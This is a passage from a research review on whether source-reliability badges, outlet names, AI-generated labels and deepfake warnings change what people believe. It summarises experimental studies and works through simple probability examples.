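Repetition can also make a discounted claim more credible. People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that people rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

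The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is that it makes a statement easier to process. In ordinary life, statements that are easy to process are more often true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. By Bayes' rule, however, hearing the same outlet repeat a claim without new evidence should strengthen belief little, if at all.

Knowing that a source is unreliable reduces belief in its repeated claims, but repetition still makes them more believable. *Perceived Source Variability Versus Familiarity* (Roggeveen and Johar, 2002) describes an experiment by Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) in which people rated repeated statements from a credible source as truer than those from a non-credible one. But they still rated the non-credible source's repeated statements as truer than new statements. Begg and colleagues did not measure where participants thought they had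 heard each statement, so the result may be partly due to people forgetting that the source was unreliable.

People who forget a source may also credit its claim to someone else. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes this as the source dissociation account of the illusory truth effect, in which a claim feels familiar and people assume they heard it somewhere more reliable. In an experiment by Law, Hawkins and Craik (1998), older people were more likely than younger people to attribute repeated statements to a source outside the experiment, and repetition raised their belief more. Both differences disappeared when participants formed a mental image of each claim as they first read it.

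Roggeveen and Johar tested whether repetition increases belief because people think several sources agree. They showed 80 students testimonials for invented Australian products, such as a shampoo that "leaves hair shiny with no residue", and varied whether one or two customers had made each claim. The results of this experiment and a second one suggested that familiarity was the cause, not the number of sources. But in a third, hearing a claim from different sources did increase belief if the claim had seemed implausible at first. A rumour that spreads from a poorly rated outlet to several others might therefore gain credibility both because it becomes familiar and because several sources seem to agree.

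The effect of repetition also depends on what people do with a statement. Hawkins and Hoch (1992) found that repetition raised belief less when people had rated how true each statement was the first time they read it. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect disappeared when people focused on accuracy, whether they were exposed to a little advertising or a lot. A label might therefore partly protect readers against repetition if it prompts them to ask whether the claim is true.

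### A label shown once and a label that stays

A label on an outlet's page is visible when someone reads a story, but usually not when they repeat the story to a friend or think about it in a voting booth. The label's effect then depends on whether they remember it. In the 11 datasets where Kumkale and Albarracín could check this, agreement with the message rose less over time when more people remembered the reason to discount it.

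Kelman and Hovland tested the difference more directly in 1953. Just before measuring opinions again, they reminded some of the people who had heard a distrusted speaker who that speaker was. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's calculations, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who received the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who didn't. We would expect this pattern if a reminder restores a label's effect, but neither change was significantly different from zero (intervals −0.56 to 0.14 and −0.19 to 0.41).

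Weber (1972) instead tried to make the source more memorable by naming it 22 times in some messages and twice in others. After three weeks, there was almost no difference between the two groups. After seven weeks, agreement had fallen by 0.76 standard deviations in the group whose messages named the source 22 times and had hardly changed in the other. Albarracín and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that the sleeper effect disappears when the source is memorable. Weber's results are weak evidence for this, because agreement didn't rise even when the message named the source only twice.

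The eyewitness studies show that a warning can work well if people receive it just before they answer. But the warning in those studies was new, so they don't show whether repeating an old warning would work as well, or whether people would start to ignore a label they saw every time.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that fake news warnings seen only once helped briefly, but that partisan bias returned with time. These warnings were "disputed" tags, which concern a story's truth, so their effect may fade differently from that of a notice about an outlet. Either kind of label may also be lost when a friend passes on the story.

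## Do reliability ratings of news outlets change what readers believe?

Several browser extensions rate news outlets and show the ratings as small badges beside links. Because the badge appears with the link, readers don't need to remember a warning from weeks earlier. In surveys that draw attention to such ratings, people believe stories less when the outlet has a low rating. But when researchers added badges to people's own browsers for several weeks, they found no average change in belief.

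### How an outlet gets its rating

One of the best-known rating companies is NewsGuard, which Steve Brill and Gordon Crovitz launched in 2018, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers query misinformation and interventions to address it*. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at the time of the study, journalists and editors judged each site for NewsGuard on nine criteria and scored it from 0 to 100.

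Five of the criteria were about whether an outlet avoided repeatedly publishing false content, gathered information responsibly, corrected errors, handled the difference between news and opinion responsibly, and avoided deceptive headlines. The other four were about whether it disclosed its owners, advertising, managers and writers.

Sites that scored 60 or more received a green shield, and sites that scored lower received a red one. Wikipedia and other sites with user-generated content had a grey shield, and satirical sites such as *The Onion* had a gold one. The shields appeared in search results and social media feeds, and readers could click on them for details. Over 41% of the more than 5,000 rated sites had a red shield.

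An accurate outlet loses points if it hides its owner, so this kind of score doesn't show how often an outlet's stories are false. The shield gives even less information, because outlets that score 5 and 59 both get a red one.

### Badges in people's own browsers

Aslett and colleagues surveyed Americans in May and June 2020 and paid a random group of them to install the NewsGuard browser extension, which shows badges rating the reliability of news outlets. The badges were active for three to four weeks, and 3,337 people completed the second survey. The researchers also had browsing records for 968 participants.

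In the second survey, participants judged ten widely circulated statements, five about the Black Lives Matter movement and five about COVID-19. Six were false and four were true. The extension changed belief in both the true and the false statements by less than 0.03 standard deviations, although the study was large enough to detect effects of about 0.065. Trust in the media and in specific outlets with green shields changed by less than 0.05.

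Not everyone assigned to the extension used it, which would dilute any effect. The paper reports that 95% of the group passed an initial check that the extension was running and that 80% also passed a check in the final week, but elsewhere it says that only 57% of those who completed the second survey had installed it. Even at 57%, an average effect of 0.03 would mean only about 0.05 among people who had the extension.

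This is good evidence that the badges didn't correct people's beliefs about the news in general, but weaker evidence about whether a badge changes belief in the story beside it. The statements tested were circulating widely, so participants may have heard them from friends or on television, and may never have seen them next to a red shield.

The badges also had no significant average effect on what people read, but there was little room for improvement. In the weeks before the study, more than 65% of the participants with browsing records had visited no unreliable sites, and the average NewsGuard score of the news people read was 87.6.

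The result was different for the tenth of participants who had been reading the least reliable news. The average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the shields showed ratings, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging and the shields stopped showing them. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these readers had gradually learned which outlets were unreliable.

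NewsGuard emphasised this result in its own account of the study. It could be important, because these are the readers a rating is supposed to help. But it comes from fewer than 100 people, and the researchers looked for it only after their planned analyses had found nothing. It is also about what people read, so it doesn't show that they believed fewer false claims.

### Ratings in survey experiments

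Kim, Moravec and Dennis (2019), in *Combating Fake News on Social Media with Source Ratings*, found clearer effects. They showed Americans Facebook-style posts with invented headlines about abortion. The outlets were also invented, with names such as NewsUnion.com, so nobody could already have an opinion of them. Participants rated how believable each headline was on a seven-point scale.

In the first study, 590 people saw two headlines without ratings and then six with ratings of 4.9, 2.6 or 1.1 stars out of 5. They read that the ratings came from experts who had checked the outlet's articles, from users who had rated its articles, or from users who had rated the outlet itself. In the second study, 299 people saw headlines with high, low and no ratings in random order. The table shows how much each rating changed belief compared with unrated headlines.

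| Who gave the rating | High, study 1 | Medium, study 1 | Low, study 1 | High, study 2 | Low, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.18 | −0.45 | −0.78 | +0.03 | −0.37 |
| Users rating articles | +0.18 | −0.18 | −0.60 | +0.18 | −0.25 |
| Users rating the outlet | +0.02 | −0.27 | −0.37 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Low ratings from experts reduced belief in both studies. High ratings had little effect, and none that was statistically significant in the second study. Kim and colleagues suggest that people expect high ratings, since most products on shopping sites have them, and pay attention only when a rating is low.

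The ratings affected how willing people were to read, like or share a story mainly by changing how much they believed it. People also believed a headline more when it fit their existing opinions. In the first study, a fit one standard deviation better raised belief by 0.59 points, about three-quarters as much as a low expert rating lowered it.

Real ratings may have smaller effects than these. The researchers asked participants to assume that Facebook's experts worked "in an objective, unbiased manner", whereas real readers have to decide whether to trust the raters. The researchers also assigned the ratings at random to invented headlines, so the studies can't show whether ratings help people tell true stories from false ones.

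Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024) tested whether credibility ratings change what people believe in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*. In the study, 415 Americans used a simulated social network with 40 true and 40 false posts, such as the false claim that most people use only part of their brains. For about half of the participants, a badge showed each account's credibility from 0 to 100. Scores averaged about 55 for accounts that posted true claims and about 42 for accounts that posted false ones.

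Later, participants rated all the claims again without seeing the accounts. Those who had seen badges believed the false claims less (partial eta squared = 0.03) and the true claims more (0.05), and they were better at telling the two apart (0.07). They also liked and shared fewer false posts.

However, the badges on other accounts may not have caused this improvement. Participants in the badge group also had their own credibility score, which tended to rise when they liked or shared a true post and fall when they liked or shared a false one. These changes gave them a reason to be careful and clues about which posts were true. Every post also had accurate fact-checks in its comments. An outlet rating gives readers neither feedback on their own choices nor fact-checks of individual posts.

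### Naming the outlet without rating it

Social media companies have also tried making an outlet's name easier to see, leaving readers to judge the outlet for themselves. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested this with 12 true and 12 false headlines that had circulated on social media. Their 562 participants saw each headline with no outlet shown, with the outlet's web address in small grey text, or with its logo on a large banner.

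The outlet's visibility made no significant difference to how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones. A second study with 1,845 people compared the grey text with the banner and again found no difference. The result was the same for supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

Dias and colleagues propose that an outlet's name usually adds little to what readers can already infer from the headline. One group of participants rated how much they trusted 60 outlets, and another rated the accuracy of 600 headlines from those outlets without seeing the source. Headlines from more trusted outlets were rated more accurate, with a correlation of 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. For the 24 headlines in the first two studies, the correlation was 0.73.

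If this explanation is right, naming the outlet should matter when a headline's plausibility doesn't match readers' trust in the outlet. Dias and colleagues tested this with 2,007 people. Naming a distrusted outlet made its plausible headlines less believable, and naming a trusted outlet made its implausible headlines more believable. Naming the outlet hardly affected belief in distrusted outlets' implausible headlines or trusted outlets' plausible ones.

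Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. The researchers measured a headline's plausibility by how accurate people rated it without the outlet's name, then compared that rating with how much it changed when the name was shown. A headline that scored too high by chance without the name would tend to score lower with it, even if the name had no effect. But each headline received roughly 120 ratings with the name and 120 without, so these chance errors should have been small.

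Other studies have found that naming or highlighting the source can affect how much readers believe or trust an article. *Says Who?* (Kim and Dennis, 2019) found that highlighting the source in a post's format affected how much people believed the article. In Gallup's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018), average trust in articles was about 3.2 when readers couldn't see the outlet and about 3.1 when they could, and only some outlets lost trust.

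### Why did badges fail in the browser?

Readers may not notice badges. In two online experiments reported in *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022), readers paid little attention to labels on news stories, and the labels didn't affect how credible they found the stories. These labels seem to have described the type of story, not the outlet's reliability, but readers could miss a small shield badge just as easily. Aslett and colleagues estimate that before their study, half of their participants spent no more than a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, one of the places where the badges appeared.

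But inattention can't be the only reason labels fail. The banners in Dias and colleagues' study were large, and participants were considering the accuracy of every headline, yet the banners had no effect. A label only works if readers notice it and learn something from it.

Most people in the browser study probably learned little from the ratings, because the outlets they read had good ones. Kim and colleagues found that low ratings reduced belief while high ratings barely raised it. If real badges work the same way, someone who sees mostly green shields will keep roughly the same beliefs. Each red shield could therefore have a substantial effect even though the browser study found no average effect.

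Another possibility is that readers already distrust outlets they don't know, so a red shield would only confirm their suspicions. The evidence for this is mixed. Dias and colleagues found that people trusted mainstream outlets more than fake-news sites. But in Kim and colleagues' first study, unrated headlines from unknown outlets scored 4.82 out of 7 for believability, above the middle of the scale, and low ratings reduced belief. People may distrust a site with a strange name but not one that sounds like an ordinary news outlet.

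Politics may also limit the effect. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines. Some participants saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage. The labels made a headline seem more accurate when it matched the reader's politics, but readers discounted them when it didn't. They were also less persuasive to conservatives than to liberals and moderates. These labels described political leaning, so people might react differently to a reliability rating. Aslett and colleagues found that NewsGuard's badges had no significant effect on the reliability of the news that Republicans read.

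### Doubting true stories from bad outlets

Even when readers notice and believe a low rating, it applies to everything the outlet publishes, including true stories. Dias and colleagues fact-checked 120 headlines that people had found plausible even though they came from fake-news or highly partisan sites. They found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, and they couldn't settle the other 21. Headlines like these lost credibility when readers saw the outlet's name. Dias and colleagues therefore conclude that emphasising the source would make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

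That conclusion depends on what else people read. Suppose a reader sees 100 stories. Reliable outlets published 80 of them, including 4 false ones, and unreliable outlets published 20, of which 10 are false. The reader therefore sees 86 true stories and 14 false ones. Suppose red badges lower belief in all 20 stories from the unreliable outlets by 10 points:

fall in average belief in false stories = (10 × 10) / 14 = 7.1 points

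fall in average belief in true stories = (10 × 10) / 86 = 1.2 points

Discernment rises by about 6 points because unreliable outlets published most of the false stories but only a minority of the true ones. It rises even though the badges lowered belief in as many true stories as false ones.

Now suppose the badges affect only the plausible stories from unreliable outlets, 7 of them true and 3 false. Average belief falls by 2.1 points for false stories and 0.8 for true ones, so discernment still improves slightly. If the reader saw 50 true and 50 false stories instead, discernment would fall by 0.8 points. Dias and colleagues didn't fact-check the other 280 headlines from the distrusted sites, so we can't tell from their figures which way discernment would move.

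A badge may do less to improve the beliefs of people who read only unreliable outlets. If it lowers their belief in all the stories equally, their discernment won't improve. These readers would benefit mainly by switching to better outlets. This is another reason to repeat the browser study with more people who read a lot of unreliable news.

### Labels on government-funded media

Some labels identify who funds an outlet instead of rating it. Dias and colleagues wrote in 2020 that YouTube had published no data on whether its notices on content from government-funded organisations worked. Hovland and Weiss did something similar earlier when they attributed an article to *Pravda*, but their students already distrusted that newspaper, whereas a funding notice might identify an outlet that readers have never heard of.

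A funding notice gives readers a reason to question an outlet's trustworthiness, but how much they should discount a report depends on the story. An unreliable state broadcaster might announce a record harvest whether or not there was one, so its announcement is weak evidence. It would rarely admit to a failed harvest, so an admission is much stronger evidence. Both reports would carry the same notice, and a reader who discounted them equally would misjudge at least one.

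Public funding also doesn't mean an outlet is unreliable. The BBC is a public service broadcaster, and 61% of the British public trusted it in 2023. If a notice doesn't distinguish editorial independence from government control, readers who treat it as a warning may distrust accurate reporting.

### False stories under a trusted name

Trust in an outlet can also mislead people when someone else uses its name. In 2018, a video that seemed to show the BBC reporting the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp. A company had made it as a fictional drama, but the copies that spread no longer included its disclaimer. The BBC had to issue a clarification, and the video circulated again four years later.

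In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) describe this problem and test it with 2,580 British WhatsApp users. Each participant saw a mock-up of a true or false message about climate change or voter identification laws. The message either carried the BBC News logo and web address or named no source. Participants rated its accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

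| Source shown | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| None | 1.84 | 1.65 |

The BBC's name raised accuracy ratings of true messages by 0.17 points and of false ones by 0.24. People rated false messages with the BBC's name about as accurate as true messages with no source. People who saw the BBC's name were also more likely to say they would stay silent and less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information. All these effects were small.

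Vaccari and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that the BBC's name disrupted people's ability to tell true messages from false ones. The difference in believability between true and false messages fell from 0.19 points without a source to about 0.12 with one, a change that chance could easily explain (p = 0.47). The result fits a simpler explanation, that the name made both kinds of message more believable by about the same amount.

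Readers can reasonably trust the BBC, but they also need to consider whether a message really came from it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the BBC is reliable, and that an unreliable source or a forger would make a given claim half the time, whether or not it was true. A genuine BBC report should then raise the reader's belief in the claim from 50% to 90%. If there is only a 50% chance that the message is genuine, the chance that it comes from a reliable source is 40%, and belief should rise only to 70%.

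A browser badge offers some protection because the extension rates the website a link leads to, not the logo in a picture. But it can't help with a screenshot or a forwarded video that has no link.

### Rating the story instead

A veracity label avoids some of these problems because it concerns a particular claim. In their review *Belief in False Information*, Walke and Nürnberger (2026) list 13 studies in which people believed false information more when it had no label, and they consider this one of the better-established influences on belief. They counted studies with consistent results but didn't combine the effect sizes, so the review doesn't show how much better veracity labels work than outlet ratings.

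Hoq and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by showing some participants ChatGPT's assessment of each headline instead of a Ground News label. Both kinds of label raised perceived accuracy on average. Ground News labels raised it fairly uniformly across headlines, while ChatGPT labels raised it for headlines labeled accurate and lowered it for those labeled inaccurate. Some of this difference may come from the headlines themselves, because those that ChatGPT labels inaccurate may also look doubtful to readers who don't see the label.

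The main advantage of outlet ratings is speed. As Kim and colleagues point out, fact-checkers may need days to check a story, and by then most of its readers have already seen it. An outlet's rating can appear as soon as a story does.

Putting "false" labels on some articles can also make people find unlabelled articles more credible. Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit* reports that researchers at MIT found this and called it the implied truth effect.

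A small effect of this kind can be rational. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers have labelled 10 of the 50 false ones. Of the 90 unlabelled headlines, 50 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true rises from 50% to 56%. The harm comes when readers overestimate how many false headlines fact-checkers have labelled. A reader who assumes they have labelled 40 of the 50 will put the chance at 83%.

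Outlet ratings may have the opposite effect, making unrated headlines less believable. In Kim and colleagues' first study, unrated headlines averaged 4.82 out of 7 for believability when people saw them before learning about ratings. In the second study, where unrated and rated headlines appeared together, the average was 4.42, even though the instructions explained that some outlets might not have a rating yet. *Rating news sources can help limit the spread of misinformation* (2019), an article by the same researchers in The Conversation, contrasts this with the effect of labelling only questionable headlines.

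The difference makes sense if readers ask why a label is missing. When only bad stories have labels, readers may assume that a story without one has passed a check, but when good outlets also have ratings, they may see an outlet without one as unproven. That caution could protect them from fake-news sites that vanish before anyone rates them, but it could also hurt a new local newspaper that reports accurately.

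The evidence for this loss of trust is weak because it comes from comparing two separate groups of participants, who may have differed in other ways. The statistical test also treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A better test would randomly assign people to see the same unrated stories either alone or among rated ones, and would include both true and false stories.

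## Does labelling content as AI-made reduce its influence?

Unlike a reliability rating, which describes an outlet's record, an AI label shows only how a piece of content was made. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require AI labels on some content, and supporters hope the labels will make people examine it more critically. In experiments, AI labels have made little difference to how much written arguments persuade people, although readers often rate labelled text as slightly less accurate. Warnings that a video is fake have had larger effects, but many viewers still rely on what they saw.

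### Written arguments

Gallegos and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write messages in favour of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They corrected factual errors by hand and chose topics on which few people had firm opinions, so the messages had a good chance of persuading readers. Each of the 1,601 participants read one message, labelled as the work of an "expert AI model", labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or not labelled at all.

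The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and by nearly the same amount in all three groups. The labels made little difference even though most people noticed and believed them: 92.0% of participants who saw a label believed it.

| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
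| AI label against human label, only people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

Compared with the human-expert label, the AI label could have reduced the messages' influence by up to 2.9 points, or 30%. Compared with no label, it could have reduced it by up to 18%. Among people who believed the labels, the reduction could be as large as 3.7 points, so this analysis doesn't exclude the 3-point difference the researchers had planned to detect. But this analysis left out 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, and these people may have been harder or easier to persuade than the rest.

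The comparison with no label is the best guide to what a labelling law would do, because human authors would not have to label their work. It may slightly understate the effect of learning that an AI wrote something, since 31% of people who saw no label already thought an AI wrote the text. The AI label raised that share to 94.6%. If the label worked only by changing this belief, it could have reduced the text's influence by up to about 2.7 points among the people whose belief about the author it changed.

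The AI label also called its author an expert, so it wasn't a warning that the source was unreliable. A plainer label might do more, but there is little evidence of this so far. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the EU's AI label on a chatbot that argued for a policy and ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between a chatbot with a plain AI notice and one without.

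Older people may react more strongly to AI labels. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, older participants responded 3.13 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one (interval 0.46 to 5.80). However, age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested, and the result was only just significant after they adjusted for testing all five.

Other research is mixed. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with about 54,000 people. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI communicators had less effect on what people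 said they intended to do. The communicators in these experiments may have differed in more than their labels.

### Headlines and articles

AI labels have a clearer effect when people judge accuracy. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had written half the headlines from the articles' text, and people had written the rest. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 6, and others rated how likely they would be to share them.

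Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points (interval 0.08 to 0.33). The effect was similar for true and false headlines. Headlines written by people lost about as much credibility when they were given the AI label. Participants seemed to react to the label itself rather than to any flaw it helped them notice.

However, participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Across the accuracy and sharing ratings, the AI label lowered scores by 2.66% of the scale, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33%.

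The AI label couldn't improve discernment in this study because AI headlines were false no more often than human ones. Suppose someone reads 100 headlines, 20 of them written by AI, and a label lowers belief in each of those 20 by 4 points. If 10% of both the AI and human headlines are false, average belief falls by 0.8 points for true and false headlines alike. If half of the AI headlines are false and the human ones are unchanged, it falls by 0.5 points for true headlines and 2.2 for false ones. A label like this helps readers only if AI content is less reliable than the other content they see.

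Altay and Gilardi ran a second study, with roughly 3,000 American and British participants, to find out why people doubted the labelled headlines. They told one group that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style. They told a second group that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. A fourth group saw labels without an explanation.

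The labels reduced ratings by 0.08 points when people were told that AI had done everything, and by 0.10 when they were given no explanation of the label. They had no significant effect in the other two groups. People seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no journalist was involved. A label that explained the AI's role could prevent some needless doubt about accurate reporting.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant implied truth effect, in which labelling some headlines makes unlabelled ones seem more credible, but their second study doesn't rule one out. In that study, the AI labels raised ratings of unlabelled headlines by 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. An increase of 0.11 points would be about as large as the drop in ratings of the labelled headlines.

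In Wang and colleagues' experiment, labelling an article on universal basic income as AI-made lowered its accuracy ratings by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Support for the policy fell by 0.022 points, with an interval implied by the test result from a fall of about 0.11 to a rise of about 0.06. But everyone read an article, so we can't tell from this study how much the article itself had persuaded people.

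Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. This weakened the label's effect, although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite. The results imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. Some of the doubt may therefore come from unfamiliarity with AI. The data are from mid-2024, and the label's effect may have weakened since then as more people have used chatbots.

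An AI label can also lower people's opinion of whoever used the AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. It also describes a study by Rae in which a label didn't change trust in the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified.

It is not clear why accuracy ratings fell in these studies but not in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. Their labels called the AI an expert, which may have prevented a similar fall. The type of content may also matter, because readers have little except the source to judge a headline by, while the policy messages gave evidence that could persuade readers whoever had written them. But that would not explain why the label lowered accuracy ratings for the article on basic income, which also contained arguments.

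### How it was made, or whether it misleads

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn it could mislead. They ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

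In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a "manipulated" label and 0.23 for a "false" label. Only the difference between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label stating both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The results imply that either statement alone would have lowered it by a little over 0.2.

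The AI label was therefore more than half as effective as the "false" label for images, but less than a third as effective for headlines. This comparison is rough because the studies used different materials, but there is good reason to expect the AI label to matter more for images. A photograph of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened, since someone had to be there to take it. A picture made by an AI doesn't provide that evidence. A headline about the same arrest could be just as accurate whether a person or an AI wrote it.

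Lower belief didn't make people much less willing to spread the posts. The AI label changed their stated willingness to share by −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment (interval −0.15 to 0.08) and −0.07 in the second (−0.18 to 0.04). In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI all reduced willingness to share. People may share an image because it is funny or striking, and learning that an AI made it doesn't necessarily make it less so.

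Because every post was misleading, these experiments can't show whether the labels would also make people doubt accurate posts with AI illustrations. Wittenberg and colleagues also note that some participants missed the labels at first, which would probably happen more often in a busy feed.

### Did an AI label make false posts more believable?

One study found that an AI label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Their 433 participants rated the credibility of four true posts and four false ones from 1 to 5. Survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice saying that AI had generated the content.

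The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.209 points. For false posts, Lin and Zhang report a coefficient of −0.922, which appears to be the difference between the notice's effects on false and true posts. If so, the notice raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points (0.922 − 0.209). This is a large change on a five-point scale and, based on the statistical test, unlikely to be due to chance.

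The way the researchers chose the posts may partly explain this. After a pretest with 50 people, they kept true posts rated above 3.5 for credibility and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If the notice merely distracted people or made them less sure of their judgments, their ratings might have moved toward the middle of the scale. That would lower ratings of true posts and raise ratings of false ones, even if nobody thought AI was more trustworthy. But ratings of false posts moved much further than ratings of true ones, which an equal pull toward the middle would explain only if the false posts started near 1.5 and the true posts near 3.5.

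The result may also depend on which eight posts were used. Lin and Zhang found no significant differences in credibility between individual posts, but they acknowledge that the check had little power with so few posts. There were some signs that the topic mattered, since a negative attitude to AI weakened the rise in credibility for false posts about food but not about disease.

Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite result, that the notice would lower belief in false posts and raise it in true ones. They now suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes false factual claims more convincing, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less convincing. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West. These ideas are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

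The lower ratings for true posts agree with the research on headlines and articles, but the higher ratings for false posts conflict with it. Altay and Gilardi's label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, and Nahar and colleagues' "AI" label hardly changed ratings of fallacious comments. The increase for false posts needs replication, preferably with many more posts, including some that people find neither very believable nor very doubtful.

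### Fake confessions on video

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that tested whether people could disregard a video after learning that it was fake. Two of them used a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit to taking a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by replacing one actor's face with another's.

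The first experiment had 175 American participants. 75 saw the deepfake after a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The other 100 saw a version in which slot machine noise hid the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The average rating was 0.87 after the deepfake and −0.40 after the version with the hidden words. Among people who saw the deepfake, 53.3% thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12.0% of the others. Those who saw the deepfake also thought him less suitable for public office. But nobody saw the deepfake without a warning, so this experiment can't show how much the warning helped.

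The second experiment, with 275 Americans, filled this gap. It also included the real video, in which an actor spoke the same words, and a generic warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos".

| Video and warning | Guilt rating | Belief that the video was fake | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words hidden, no warning | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
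| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Real video, generic warning | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Real video, specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |

Relative to the version with the hidden words, the specific warning removed 63% of the deepfake's influence on guilt ratings and the generic warning removed 58%. The difference between the warnings was not significant, but these groups had only 34 and 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference. The specific warning made people much more likely to think the video was fake. The generic warning did not, so it may have lowered guilt ratings by making people unsure about video evidence in general.

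Both warnings also reduced the real video's influence on guilt ratings. The generic warning removed 28% of that influence, and the specific warning, which was false in this case, removed 36%. A politician caught on camera might therefore benefit from calling a genuine recording a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings because such warnings could make people cynical about all video. Their results support this concern, but the generic warning lowered guilt ratings about twice as much for the deepfake as for the real video (1.41 points compared with 0.69). This difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, whether the warning helps overall would depend on how many of the videos people see are fake.

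The third experiment used a different story and a video generated entirely with newer AI technology. In it, a fictional vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating a burger. Among the 223 British participants, 87.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning believed this because of the video, compared with 56.0% of those who saw a specific warning. The experiment had no version without the confession, so we don't know how many people would have believed it anyway.

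Some participants relied on the confession even though they said the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake said it was fake, and 53.8% of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. So did 44.7% of the 47 people who said it was fake in the second experiment and 50.0% of the 30 who said so in the third. When asked why they thought the video was fake, these people more often mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw, than the warning.

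However, some of them may have been unsure, because the researchers seem to have included anyone who answered "maybe yes" when asked if the video was fake. A viewer who isn't certain should still give the confession some weight. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief in Carter's guilt and thinks there is an 80% chance that the video is fake. If a real confession would prove his guilt and a fake one is no evidence either way, their belief should be:

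0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

The fictional setting is a bigger problem. Carter didn't exist, so participants knew little about him beyond the video, and some may have judged him as they would a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they say they can't rule it out.

### Warning about the video and discrediting the witness

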